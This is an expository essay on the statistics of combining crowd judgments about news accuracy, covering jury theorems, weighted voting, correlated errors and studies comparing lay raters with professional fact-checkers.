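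Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best rule for independent raters, which Nitzan and Paroush had also published in 1982. Each vote gets the weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the answer with the larger total weight wins. The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. A "true" vote from a rater with competence $p_i$ multiplies the odds that the item is true by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a "false" vote divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Raters at exactly one half get no weight, and raters below it get a negative weight, because their votes point the wrong way.

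If all the raters are equally competent, the chance that the majority is right depends only on the margin between the two sides. With 60% competence, a vote of 3 to 0 and a vote of 52 to 49 both give a 77% chance that the majority is right. However, a near-even split among 101 raters is a sign that the assumption of 60% competence is wrong.

In Shapley and Grofman's example, two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the stronger two alone, because the weaker three can outvote them. A weighted vote that follows the stronger two when they agree and uses the other three to break ties would be right 92.7% of the time.

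For a fact-checker who is right 80% of the time and lay raters who are right 60% of the time, the formula gives the fact-checker's vote about 3.4 times the weight of a lay vote. Adding up to three lay raters to one fact-checker therefore doesn't improve accuracy, because even a unanimous three shouldn't overrule the fact-checker. A larger crowd does improve it. A majority vote of 17 lay raters matches the fact-checker's 80%, and adding the fact-checker as an eighteenth equal vote, with a coin toss to settle ties, raises accuracy to about 83%. With the formula's weights, the fact-checker decides whenever the lay raters split by one or three votes, and accuracy rises to about 86%. Under these assumptions, a developer who already has both kinds of label should combine them rather than choose one.

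Developers who want to weight raters by competence don't know how competent each rater is. Grofman and colleagues offer a partial solution. They report that a rater's rate of agreement with the majority, minus one half, is roughly proportional to the rater's competence, minus one half. A platform could therefore estimate which raters are better without an answer key, but only if raters' errors are independent. A rater who believes the same hoaxes as everyone else will agree with the majority very often and so receive a large weight.

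### When raters make two kinds of error

So far, each rater has had the same chance of being right about true items as about false ones. In practice, people may be much better at recognising true items than false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that, when competence depends on which answer is correct, it must exceed one half in both cases, not just on average. In a court, for example, a judge must be more likely right than wrong about guilty defendants and also about innocent ones.

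Suppose lay raters call 90% of true items "accurate", but also call 70% of false items "accurate", so their competence is 90% on true items and 30% on false ones. If half the items are true, their average competence is 60%, the same as for the lay raters in the table, whose panels of 25 were right 85% of the time. But a majority vote of 30 such raters labels almost every true item and about 98% of the false ones "accurate", so it is right only about 51% of the time.

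The raters can still partly distinguish true items from false ones, because they call true items "accurate" more often. A true item should get about 27 "accurate" votes out of 30 and a false one about 21. The majority rule requires only 16, which is below both. If the platform instead requires 25 votes, only 7.7% of false items pass and only 7.3% of true items fail, so the same votes produce the correct label about 92.5% of the time.

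The number 25 comes from the same reasoning as the log-odds weights. An "accurate" vote is weak evidence because it is only about 1.3 times (0.9/0.7) as likely for a true item as for a false one, while an "inaccurate" vote is three times (0.3/0.1) as likely for a false item as for a true one. On a logarithmic scale, one "inaccurate" vote counts as much as about four "accurate" ones, and the evidence balances at 24.4 "accurate" votes.

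Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe a general version of this result, which they credit to Kilinc (2025). Raters with a known lean need not be competent on both sides, as long as their two competences add up to more than 1, as 0.9 and 0.3 do. The group must then replace the median with another position in the ranked ratings. For instance, requiring 25 votes out of 30 is the same as ranking the ratings from lowest to highest and taking the sixth.

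### CREDBANK's generous raters

CREDBANK, where nearly every event had a majority for "Certainly Accurate", looks like a case of this kind. The only event with a majority for "inaccurate" was a rumour that Chris Callahan, a kicker for Baylor University's football team, had died during the 2015 Cotton Bowl. Callahan was tweeting about his supposed death after the game, and it apparently took evidence this direct for a majority of these raters to reject a story.

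Buntain and Golbeck therefore called majority votes "uninformative". The median would have been no better, since it equals +2 whenever more than half the raters choose +2. This drawback comes from the median's main advantage, which is that a few extreme ratings can't move it. Dietrich and List recommend the median partly because a rater gains nothing by exaggerating, whereas a rater can easily lower a mean by giving the lowest possible score. But in CREDBANK only the few low ratings distinguished most events from each other, and the mean reflected them.

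The average event scored 1.7 out of 2, and Buntain and Golbeck's cutoffs were 1.9 for "true" and 1.467 for "false". These cutoffs can label an event "false" even when most raters thought it was certainly accurate. That is an odd reading of what the raters meant, but shifting the threshold makes sense because, when nearly every event gets top marks, a few hesitant raters may be a strong warning sign.

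The crowd labels in the Twitter study may therefore have been informative, even though Condorcet's theorem, applied to the majority votes, does not support them. But the ranking is useful only if false events tended to get lower ratings than true ones, and nobody has checked whether they did. The cutoff is also a problem. The threshold of 25 came from known error rates, but Buntain and Golbeck chose theirs so that each label would cover 15% of events, which produces the same number of "false" labels however many events are false. If 20 events in every 1,000 were false, at least 130 of the 150 with the lowest ratings would be true.

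### When most items are true

A lopsided mix of items also makes accuracy figures misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia's formula for a rater's overall competence averages their accuracy on true and false items, weighted by how common each is. If 95% of items are true, the raters who miss 70% of false items are still right 87% of the time overall, but someone who called every item true would be right 95% of the time.

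The best threshold also changes. Shapley and Grofman note that if one answer is more likely from the start, the group should require more than an ordinary majority to choose the other. The table compares four rules on 1,000 items, 950 true and 50 false, with the same 30 raters as before.

| Rule for passing an item | False items caught (of 50) | True items wrongly flagged (of 950) | Overall accuracy |
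|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| At least 16 "accurate" votes | 1 | 0 | 95.1% |
| At least 23 | 36 | 7 | 97.9% |
| At least 25 | 46 | 70 | 92.7% |

The majority rule is over 95% accurate but almost useless, since it catches only one of the 50 false items. Requiring 25 votes catches nearly all of them but has the lowest accuracy in the table. Requiring 23 gives the highest accuracy, but a platform that cares more about missed false items than about false alarms might still prefer 25. The choice matters even more for training a classifier, because the majority rule would supply only one correct example of a false item, while requiring 25 votes would supply 46 correct examples mixed with 70 mistakes.

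All these figures assume that every false item fools 70% of raters. If half of the false items fooled 50% of raters and the other half fooled 90%, the average would still be 70%, but the threshold of 25 votes would let through about 46% of false items instead of 8%.

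## What happens when raters share the same errors

When some false items are much more convincing than others, raters' errors are not independent, even if the raters never meet. In the last example, if one rater calls a false item accurate, the item is more likely to be one of the convincing ones, so the chance that a second rater is also fooled rises from 70% to about 76%. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.19, but that was enough for nearly half of the false items to pass the threshold.

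### Independence given the truth

Two competent raters should agree more often than chance because both respond to the truth. Condorcet's theorem allows for this because it requires their judgments to be independent only once the truth about an item is fixed.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish this condition from three other kinds of independence by looking at what causes people's opinions. In their courtroom example, one juror's "guilty" opinion is evidence that the defendant is guilty, and therefore that a second juror thinks so too. If the defendant's guilt or innocence is the only thing that influences both jurors, someone who already knows the truth can't learn anything about the second opinion from the first. But if sunny weather also makes jurors see the good in people, one juror's "innocent" opinion is evidence of sunshine, and so of more "innocent"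 opinions from the others, even for someone who knows the truth.

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but doesn't make their votes independent, according to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Voters may still share evidence, concepts and methods, or be distracted by the same noisy room. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) notes that, outside the courtroom, people also watch the same news, browse the same websites and have the same cognitive biases.

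Shared evidence is probably the most serious of these problems for misinformation. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails when jurors can learn the truth only through evidence they all see. A bigger jury then adds interpretations of the evidence but no new evidence. CREDBANK's thirty raters were in much the same position because they read roughly the same tweets.

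### Easy items and hard items

One can restore independence by holding fixed more than the truth. Raters who all see the same forged photograph may well err independently, given that photograph. But the theorem then requires each of them to have a better than even chance of being right when they see it, and a good forgery will fool most people. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) shows that, in general, the more circumstances one fixes to make independence plausible, the less plausible it becomes that raters are competent in all of them.

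Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem in which some problems are easy and others are hard. On a hard problem, the evidence misleads people, as when every witness in a trial lies or a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that gave a rare false negative. Each rater is right with probability $p$ on easy problems and $1-p$ on hard ones. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy.

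Suppose that 80% of items are easy, and that raters are right 70% of the time on easy items and 30% of the time on hard ones. A single rater is right 62% of the time overall. A majority vote of 25 raters is right 79% of the time, and no majority vote can exceed 80%, however large the crowd. The 25 raters do better overall, but on hard items their majority vote is right only about 2% of the time, compared with 30% for a single rater.

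Even the average improvement depends on the symmetry between $p$ and $1-p$. If raters are right 90% of the time on the easy 60% of items and 45% of the time on the rest, a single rater is right 72% of the time, while the majority vote of a very large crowd is right only 60% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on the hard items from 45% to almost zero, but raises it on the easy items only from 90% to almost 100%.

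Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a reason to expect more easy problems than hard ones. People who noticed that they were usually wrong could reverse their opinions and become usually right. This argument seems weak for misinformation because it depends on feedback, and someone who believes a false story may never learn that it was false. Reversing opinions also wouldn't help with a minority of hard items unless raters could recognise them.

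### The effective number of raters

For averages, a simple formula gives the cost of shared errors. Suppose each of $n$ raters has an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two raters have correlation $r$. The variance of the total error is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

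With $k$ independent raters, the variance would be $s^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters, which is how many independent raters would be as informative:

$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As $n$ grows, $k$ approaches $1/r$. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit of $1/r$ when combining experts' probability estimates.

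| Actual number of raters | Effective number if r = 0.01 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 23.3 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, thirty raters are equivalent to about 7.7 independent raters, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than 10. CREDBANK's single-rater correlation is also about 0.10, but it can't be used in the formula because it measures how closely raters' scores agree, and raters can agree because they both recognized the truth or because they made the same mistake. Only shared mistakes reduce the effective number of raters, and separating them from correct agreement requires an answer key.

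Correlation also weakens majority votes, but its effect is harder to predict. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved that Condorcet's conclusions hold if the average correlation between votes stays below a certain limit. In *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Kaniovski (2008) explains that larger juries can tolerate less correlation, and derives a formula for the case where votes are correlated only in pairs. By this formula, if each rater is right 60% of the time and the correlation is 0.2, a majority vote is right 61.9% of the time with three raters, 61.3% with five and 59.4% with seven. The seven correlated raters therefore do slightly worse than a single rater, while seven independent raters would be right 71% of the time.

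That result depends heavily on how the raters' errors depend on one another. Under the different pattern in Kaniovski's second theorem, correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. A developer who knows only the average correlation therefore can't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, although the formula for averages still holds.

Shared errors also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a label is correct. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 AI advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 will be wrong on about one item in 20 million. A hidden score determines whether each adviser is right or wrong. When those scores have a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong on about one item in 2,000. At a correlation of 0.5, they are all wrong on about one in 66. The same arithmetic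 applies to human raters.

### When a crowd beats a panel of experts

The formula for the effective number treats all raters alike. To compare lay raters with experts, Resnick and colleagues use the model from the discussion of averages, in which a judgement is the truth plus a group offset plus rater noise. They give each group its own offset, which can differ from article to article, and divide it into a part due to limited expertise and a part due to ideology. Experts have an offset too, and this changes the comparison. Let $b_L$ and $\sigma_L$ be the typical size of the lay raters' offset and noise, and $b_E$ and $\sigma_E$ those of the experts. If the noise is independent, the average of $n$ lay raters has a smaller expected squared error than the average of $m$ experts when

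$$b_L^2 + \frac{\sigma_L^2}{n} < b_E^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{m}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n > \frac{\sigma_L^2}{b_E^2 - b_L^2 + \sigma_E^2/m}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, no crowd is large enough.

The table shows how many lay raters it takes to beat fact-checker panels of different sizes. In this example, the lay raters have an offset of 0.5 and noise of 1.5, as before, and the fact-checkers have an offset of 0.2 and noise of 0.8.

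| Fact-checkers on the panel | Panel's expected squared error | Lay raters needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.253 | 676 |
| 4 | 0.20 | No number is enough |

Six lay raters beat one fact-checker because averaging removes most of their noise, while a single fact-checker's rating is still noisy. Averaging also removes much of the noise from a panel of three fact-checkers, which leaves its error just above 0.25, the floor for lay raters' error however many are averaged. Matching that panel takes more than 675 lay raters. A panel of four fact-checkers has an error below 0.25, so no number of lay raters can match it.

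The lay raters' errors here also have a correlation of 0.1 if their shared offset varies around zero from one article to the next. The offset then contributes 0.25 to their total squared error of 2.5, and the correlation between two raters' errors equals that share of the total.

Reducing the offset helps a large crowd far more than reducing the noise. If the lay raters' offset fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the number of them needed to beat three fact-checkers would drop from 676 to 25. Halving their noise would only reduce the number to 169. So instructions that correct a common misunderstanding could help more than adding hundreds of raters.

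The result is just as sensitive to the experts' offset, which is harder to measure. If the fact-checkers also shared an offset of 0.5, each would be equivalent to only about 3.5 lay raters, and 11 lay raters would beat a panel of three. If their offset were larger than the lay raters', a big enough crowd would beat any number of fact-checkers.

Scoring both panels against a held-out fact-checker can hide this, because an offset that all fact-checkers share doesn't count against them. Suppose the lay offset of 0.5 and the fact-checkers' offset of 0.2 point the same way on some set of articles. The two groups' typical views are then only 0.3 apart. A panel of 19 lay raters would come closer to the held-out fact-checker's ratings than a panel of three fact-checkers would, but it would take 676 lay raters to come closer to the truth.

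If the offsets point in opposite directions, the groups are 0.7 apart. No crowd could then match even two fact-checkers on this test, although 21 lay raters would be closer to the truth than those two. Measuring correlation instead of distance removes part of the problem, because an offset that is the same for every article doesn't affect a correlation. But deception and politics are likely to produce offsets that vary between articles, which do affect it.

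### Stories written to mislead

Visitors to the Plymouth show who guessed the ox's weight made errors in both directions, and nobody had made the animal look lighter than it was. A hoaxer, by contrast, chooses the wording, the picture and the supposed source to push every reader the same way, so a successful hoax gives its readers a large shared error.

Lay raters may therefore judge most news competently and still be right less than half the time on the false stories a platform most wants to catch. Somebody has worked to make these stories hard to judge, so they are not, in Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, a random sample. Neither high average accuracy nor strong agreement among raters would rule out poor accuracy on these stories.

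How much shared errors matter depends on how convincing the false story is. Most readers may see through the cruder ones, some of which are written to earn money from clicks rather than to convince careful readers. The argument is strongest for false stories that imitate ordinary reporting and those that begin as honest mistakes by usually reliable sources.

Asking raters to look for evidence outside the article should make deception harder, but Resnick and colleagues warn that this may not last. If platforms rely on crowds, people spreading disinformation could plant pages that seem to corroborate a story and push them up the search results. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an older model that shows how little influence such a page would need. In this model, a jury has an "opinion leader", and each of the other jurors copies the leader's view with some probability.

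Suppose raters are right 60% of the time when they judge for themselves, but a fraction $c$ of them repeat what the top search result claims. If that page is wrong, the share of raters who are right is $0.6(1-c)$, which drops below one half once $c$ exceeds one sixth. Above that level, the majority of a very large crowd is right only when the page is right, even if most raters judge for themselves.

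Experts are probably harder to fool with a hoax, because they can call witnesses or obtain records that the hoaxer doesn't control. But they share errors too. Until the 1960s, doctors routinely removed children's tonsils, often unnecessarily, partly because they had little evidence and copied one another. Fact-checkers who learned the same methods, read the same newspapers and phone the same press office could likewise all misjudge a news story in the same way. A panel of less skilled judges can therefore do better than a panel of more skilled ones if their errors are more independent.

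Politics could also bias experts in the same direction. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, the journalists' ratings were closer to those of liberal lay raters than to those of conservative ones. If the liberal raters were biased, the journalists probably were too. Alternatively, the liberal raters may have judged these articles more accurately than the conservative raters did. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right, because the truth about each article is unobserved.

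### Remedies and their limits

Mixing groups of raters can reduce shared errors if the groups' errors differ. If liberals rate an article 0.8 points too high and conservatives rate it 0.6 points too low, a crowd with equal numbers of each will rate it only 0.1 points too high, because the errors mostly cancel. But if both groups rate a health hoax 0.5 points too high, a politically balanced crowd will also rate it 0.5 points too high.

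Balancing a crowd between two groups can also make its ratings less accurate. If one group rates a topic accurately and the other rates it one point too high, the average of an equal mix will be half a point too high, and the platform would do better to use only the accurate group. Without an answer key, however, the platform doesn't know which group is accurate, so a balanced crowd is a reasonable precaution. It may also seem fairer to users, but agreement between the groups doesn't prove that a story is true.

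Another approach is to pick better raters. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, propose ranking people by expertise and averaging the judgments of the top three to six. They tested this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people and on about 28,000 economists' forecasts made between 1969 and 2009. The small groups' averages consistently beat the person with the best record, and matched or beat the average of everyone.

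The rule works because it removes the weakest judges without relying on a single favourite. Relying on one is risky. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate forecaster on a panel of roughly 50 in the second half of 2005, but in the next six months he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) adds that a simple average often beats the person a group considers its most knowledgeable member.

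A select crowd can also get below the error floor that limits an ordinary crowd. Thirty of the lay raters in the earlier example have an expected squared error of 0.325, while five better raters, with an offset of 0.3 and noise of 1.0, would have 0.29.

Skilled raters are hard to identify. Mannes and colleagues note that selecting them requires valid signs of expertise, ideally a record of past performance that predicts future performance, and that people often rely on poor signs such as confidence or talkativeness. For misinformation, a record of performance usually means agreement with fact-checkers. Choosing raters on that basis may well improve the crowd, but it also favours raters who share the fact-checkers' systematic error.

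Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a remedy that needs no track record. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

Suppose 65 of 100 raters believe a false report that a hospital has closed its maternity ward. They see nothing suspicious about it and predict that 90% of raters will call it true. The other 35 know that the ward is open but realise how convincing the report is, so they predict that 60% will call it true. The average prediction is 79.5%, but only 65% actually call it true. "False" is therefore more popular than predicted, so the rule selects it even though most raters answered "true".

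MIT reported that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority voting. The test questions covered US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks at auction. That is a large improvement for one extra question, but none of these tasks involved anyone trying to deceive the crowd.

The rule can find the right answer when only a minority knows the truth and understands why others don't. It can't help when nobody in the crowd has the relevant information, which may be common in the first hours of a breaking story. People who know how the rule works could also manipulate it. A group that wanted a false story to pass could call it true while predicting that few others would, which would make "true" look surprisingly popular.

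A more direct remedy is to give raters different evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient, so each doctor adds new information. Even then, something unusual about the patient's body might distort every test. For a news story, the nearest equivalent would be raters who each contacted a different witness. Separate web searches are easier, but they may all lead to the same few pages.

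### Predictions that evidence can test

If this account is right, studies of real raters should find the following:

- Adding lay raters helps a lot at first and very little after the first few dozen, and even very large crowds remain noticeably wrong on some items.
- Crowds beat a single expert fairly easily, but their advantage shrinks or disappears against the average of three or four.
- Lay raters do worst, compared with experts, on false stories that imitate reliable reporting. Where a story fools most individual raters, a majority vote of a large crowd is wrong more often than a single rater.
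- Large crowds gain more from averaging when raters look for evidence separately than when they all read the same evidence, even if the shared evidence helps each individual just as much.
- Politically balanced crowds beat one-sided crowds on stories that push the two sides in opposite directions, but have no advantage on stories that fool both.

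## Lay raters and fact-checkers judging the same articles

Buntain and Golbeck suggested having crowd workers and journalists judge the same threads. Other researchers have since done this with news articles. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd can match professional fact-checkers, while Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, concluded that crowds fall short of them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams scored their crowds and their experts in different ways.

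### How often fact-checkers agree

Facebook gave Allen and colleagues links to 796 articles. The researchers dropped 299 because neither the headline nor the opening sentence contained a factual claim, and another 34 because the links no longer worked. They picked their 207 articles at random from the rest. Requiring a factual claim made the task cleaner, but it probably also removed many articles that mislead without making one.

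The three fact-checkers were freelancers with more than 2,000 hours of paid fact-checking between them. They first rated 20 trial articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and discussed their disagreements with the researchers, who judged the disagreements to be reasoned rather than careless. They then rated the remaining articles without consulting each other.

Each fact-checker also labelled every article "True", "Misleading", "False" or "Not sure". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Two fact-checkers picked at random would therefore agree on about 63% of articles. The study reports a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that two fact-checkers would agree on about 41% of articles by chance.

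The three fact-checkers' graded ratings agreed more on the 98 non-political articles, with an average correlation of 0.69, than on the 109 political ones, with 0.56. The average across all articles was 0.62. The closest pair of fact-checkers had a correlation of 0.81 and the most distant pair 0.53, so the remaining pair must also have been at about 0.53. Two of the fact-checkers therefore agreed closely, and the third differed from both. With a different third fact-checker, the benchmark for the crowd could have been much higher.

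Still, 0.62 isn't unusually low. Allen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of FactCheck.org with PolitiFact that found a correlation of 0.66. The four journalists whom Resnick and colleagues recruited also rated these 207 articles, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other.

### What the crowds achieved

The lay raters spent an average of 36 seconds on each article. Half of them also saw the publisher's web address. About 100 people rated each article, and the researchers used these ratings to simulate smaller crowds. For each even crowd size from 2 to 26, they drew 1,000 random crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and correlated each crowd's average ratings with the three fact-checkers' average ratings.

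Crowds of eight who saw the publisher had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers, not significantly different from the fact-checkers' correlation of 0.62 with each other. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, because the confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.65 includes values well below 0.62. Crowds of 22 reached 0.66, significantly higher than 0.62. Seeing the publisher raised the correlation by only 0.03 to 0.06.

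The researchers also tested how well the crowd's average rating could separate articles that most fact-checkers called true from the rest. With 26 raters, the AUC was 0.86 if they saw the publisher and 0.83 if they didn't. By then, adding raters no longer raised it, roughly as the theory of averaging predicts. The AUC was at least 0.90 for the 102 articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, but between 0.74 and 0.78 for the other 105. Some of that drop may come from errors in the fact-checkers' verdicts, since a majority verdict is more likely to be wrong when one of the three disagrees.

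At 15 cents a minute, ten lay ratings cost about $0.90 per article, and ratings from the crowd of 22 would cost about $2.

### Scoring the crowd and the fact-checker alike

Allen and colleagues scored their crowds against the average of three fact-checkers, but their benchmark of 0.62 is the correlation between two individual fact-checkers. Resnick and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the crowd. An average of three ratings contains less noise than a single rating, so any measure that tracks fact-checkers' ratings will usually correlate better with the average than with one fact-checker's ratings.

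The size of this advantage follows from the formula for the variance of an average. Suppose every fact-checker's ratings have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other fact-checker's. The average of three then has a variance of $(1+2\rho)/3$. If a crowd has a correlation of $c$ with each individual fact-checker, its correlation with their average is

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{(1+2\rho)/3}}$$

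With $\rho = 0.62$, the denominator is about 0.86. Dividing a correlation with one fact-checker by 0.86 gives the correlation with the average of three, and multiplying does the reverse. In this table, 0.62 and 0.66 come from the study and the other two figures from the formula.

| Whose ratings | Correlation with one fact-checker | Correlation with the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another fact-checker | 0.62 | about 0.72 |
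| Crowd of 22 who saw the publisher | about 0.57 | 0.66 |

The original comparison was between the crowd's 0.66 and the fact-checker's 0.62, which come from different columns. Within either column, the crowd scores 0.05 or 0.06 lower than the fact-checker. In their appendix, Allen and colleagues scored crowds against single fact-checkers, and Resnick and colleagues conclude from those results that even fifty lay raters did slightly worse than one fact-checker.

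The crowd of 22 looks like a decent substitute for one fact-checker but a poor one for a panel of three. If the fact-checkers' noise is independent, one fact-checker's ratings share 62% of their variation with the view that fact-checkers have in common. The figure is about 52% for the crowd and 83% for the average of all three fact-checkers.

The crowds did worse than the theory suggested, since they should have beaten a single expert fairly easily. But coming close to one fact-checker is impressive for lay raters who had done no research and had read for only 36 seconds.

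Allen and colleagues also report that crowds did particularly well relative to fact-checkers on political news. Their crowds agreed with the fact-checkers about equally on political and other articles, but the fact-checkers agreed less with each other on politics. By the same formula, the fair benchmark is about 0.67 for political articles and 0.77 for the rest. A crowd that scored 0.66 on both would roughly match a fact-checker on political articles and fall well short on the others, but only because the fact-checkers disagreed more about politics.

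Even that result may not hold with other experts. When Resnick and colleagues used their own journalists and better-informed lay raters on the same 109 political articles, about 15 lay raters matched a panel of two journalists, but even 54 did not match a panel of three. Across all their articles, about 15 lay raters matched a panel of three. They caution that results for so few articles are imprecise.

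### Popular stories from unreliable sources

Godel and colleagues studied how well crowds judge articles while a story is still spreading. Each day, they took the most popular recent article from each of three groups of low-quality news sources (left-leaning, right-leaning and no clear slant), for a total of 135 articles. About 90 Americans and six professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of its publication, producing 12,883 evaluations. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct.

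*A Modest Ox*, by two of the study's researchers (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), gives the main results as percentages of articles classified correctly. The benchmark is how often one fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the others.

| How the researchers combined the judgements | Crowd | One fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, random or politically balanced crowds | below 63% | 72.8% |
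| Simple rules, people with high political knowledge | 64% | 72.8% |
| Best machine-learning methods | 68% | 69.4% |

One simple rule is to take the crowd's most common answer. The machine-learning methods instead feed the crowd's responses into an algorithm that predicts whether an article is false. The benchmark in the last row is lower because it applies to a different set of articles.

The researchers treated these results as a clear failure for crowds. In *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?* (2021), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Godel calls the idea appealing but adds that "it wasn't effective in our experiment". That verdict seems too harsh for the best machine-learning methods, which trailed a fact-checker by only 1.4 percentage points, or about two articles in every 135. But most of the algorithms did no better than the simple rules,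 and the best result of many attempts is usually partly due to luck.

Resnick and colleagues argue that even the larger gap, between 62% accuracy for a random crowd of 25 and 69% for a single fact-checker, could be due to chance. If both were really right 65% of the time, accuracy measured on 135 articles would still vary by about eight points in either direction, so a seven-point gap would not be unusual.

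Their argument is sound for that gap but weaker for the ten-point gap between 63% and 72.8%. If the two accuracies were independent, the margin of error for their difference would be about 11 points. The real margin is probably smaller, because crowds and fact-checkers judged the same articles and the study averaged its results over hundreds of simulated crowds. It is therefore more likely than not that the fact-checkers are truly more accurate, but 135 articles are too few to settle it.

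The scoring was slightly uneven here too. Godel and colleagues compared the crowd with the whole panel's verdict, but each fact-checker with only the other fact-checkers' verdict. A smaller panel gives a noisier verdict, which probably made the single fact-checker look worse. However, the study counted ties as "not misinformation", which Resnick and colleagues note could have made the fact-checker look better instead.

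With these corrections, the two studies no longer disagree much about how crowds compare with a single fact-checker. In both, the crowd seems to perform somewhat worse.

### Which articles, and how soon

The crowds still differed in absolute accuracy. Allen and colleagues' 26-person crowds, classifying articles as true or not true, were right on 74% of the articles that had divided the fact-checkers and 83% of those that hadn't. Accuracy was well below that in the study by Godel and colleagues, at 62% to 68%, although the two studies also used different categories and different mixes of true and false articles.

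Some of the difference may come from how the researchers combined the ratings. Allen and colleagues averaged seven detailed ratings from each person and used part of the data to find the best cutoff. Taking the most common answer loses much of that detail and can't correct for a crowd that is generally too trusting. Trained algorithms can correct for that bias, which may be why the best ones did better than the simple rules.

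Sanderson and Tucker suggest three other explanations. Their study used only low-quality sources, while Facebook's list included mainstream ones. Their participants judged new articles, while many of Facebook's were months or years old and the facts were well established. Their participants also received the full article instead of only the headline and opening sentence.

The choice of sources could greatly affect how well lay raters do. If a set mixes respected newspapers with hoax sites, a rater can do quite well just by recognising which is which, but if every article comes from a dubious site, the rater has to judge the story itself. Showing the publisher made little difference in the study by Allen and colleagues, but a headline's style may already reveal what kind of site it comes from.

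Resnick and colleagues had lay raters and journalists judge 98 of the articles from low-quality sources again, weeks or months after publication. Lay raters agreed less with journalists on these articles than on others, but the journalists also agreed less with each other, and panels of 19 or more lay raters outperformed three journalists. So low-quality sources alone don't make a crowd's judgments worse than experts'. The delay may have helped, because by then raters could find follow-up reports and fact-checks. But these raters had also passed a short knowledge quiz and been encouraged to look at evidence, so the delay isn't the only possible explanation.

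*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 papers in which people rated the accuracy of true and false news. The papers covered 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of the results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, and the average difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. People made slightly bigger errors on true news than on false news, so they were a little too sceptical overall.

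Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings for about 42,000 participants, 80% of whom rated true news higher than false news on average. So for most lay raters, the probabilities of judging a true item correctly and a false item correctly seem to add up to more than 1. That is enough for a crowd to judge accurately with the right threshold, at least on the news in these studies.

That qualification matters because most of the studies took their false items from sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, where fact-checkers had already investigated the stories, and researchers probably avoid unclear cases. Three papers instead used headlines that were collected automatically as they appeared and rated soon afterwards. Participants in these studies were worse at telling true from false, and their bias reversed direction, making them too ready to believe false news.

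A crowd with that bias is like the generous raters in CREDBANK, and its majority votes will let false stories through. We can't tell from the three papers whether freshness or automatic selection made the task harder, because both changed together. This hardly matters for a platform, which faces both problems at once. The papers are also all American, so it is unclear how far the reversal extends.

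Outside the United States, the evidence comes mostly from stories already established as true or false. Arechar, Allen and colleagues, in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, ran an experiment on COVID-19 misinformation with 34,286 people. In every country, averaged lay ratings separated true headlines from false ones with high accuracy. In the studies that Pfänder and Altay combined, people outside the United States were slightly worse than those in it at telling true news from false, but still good at it. On average, they rated true news 0.99 standard deviations more accurate than false news.

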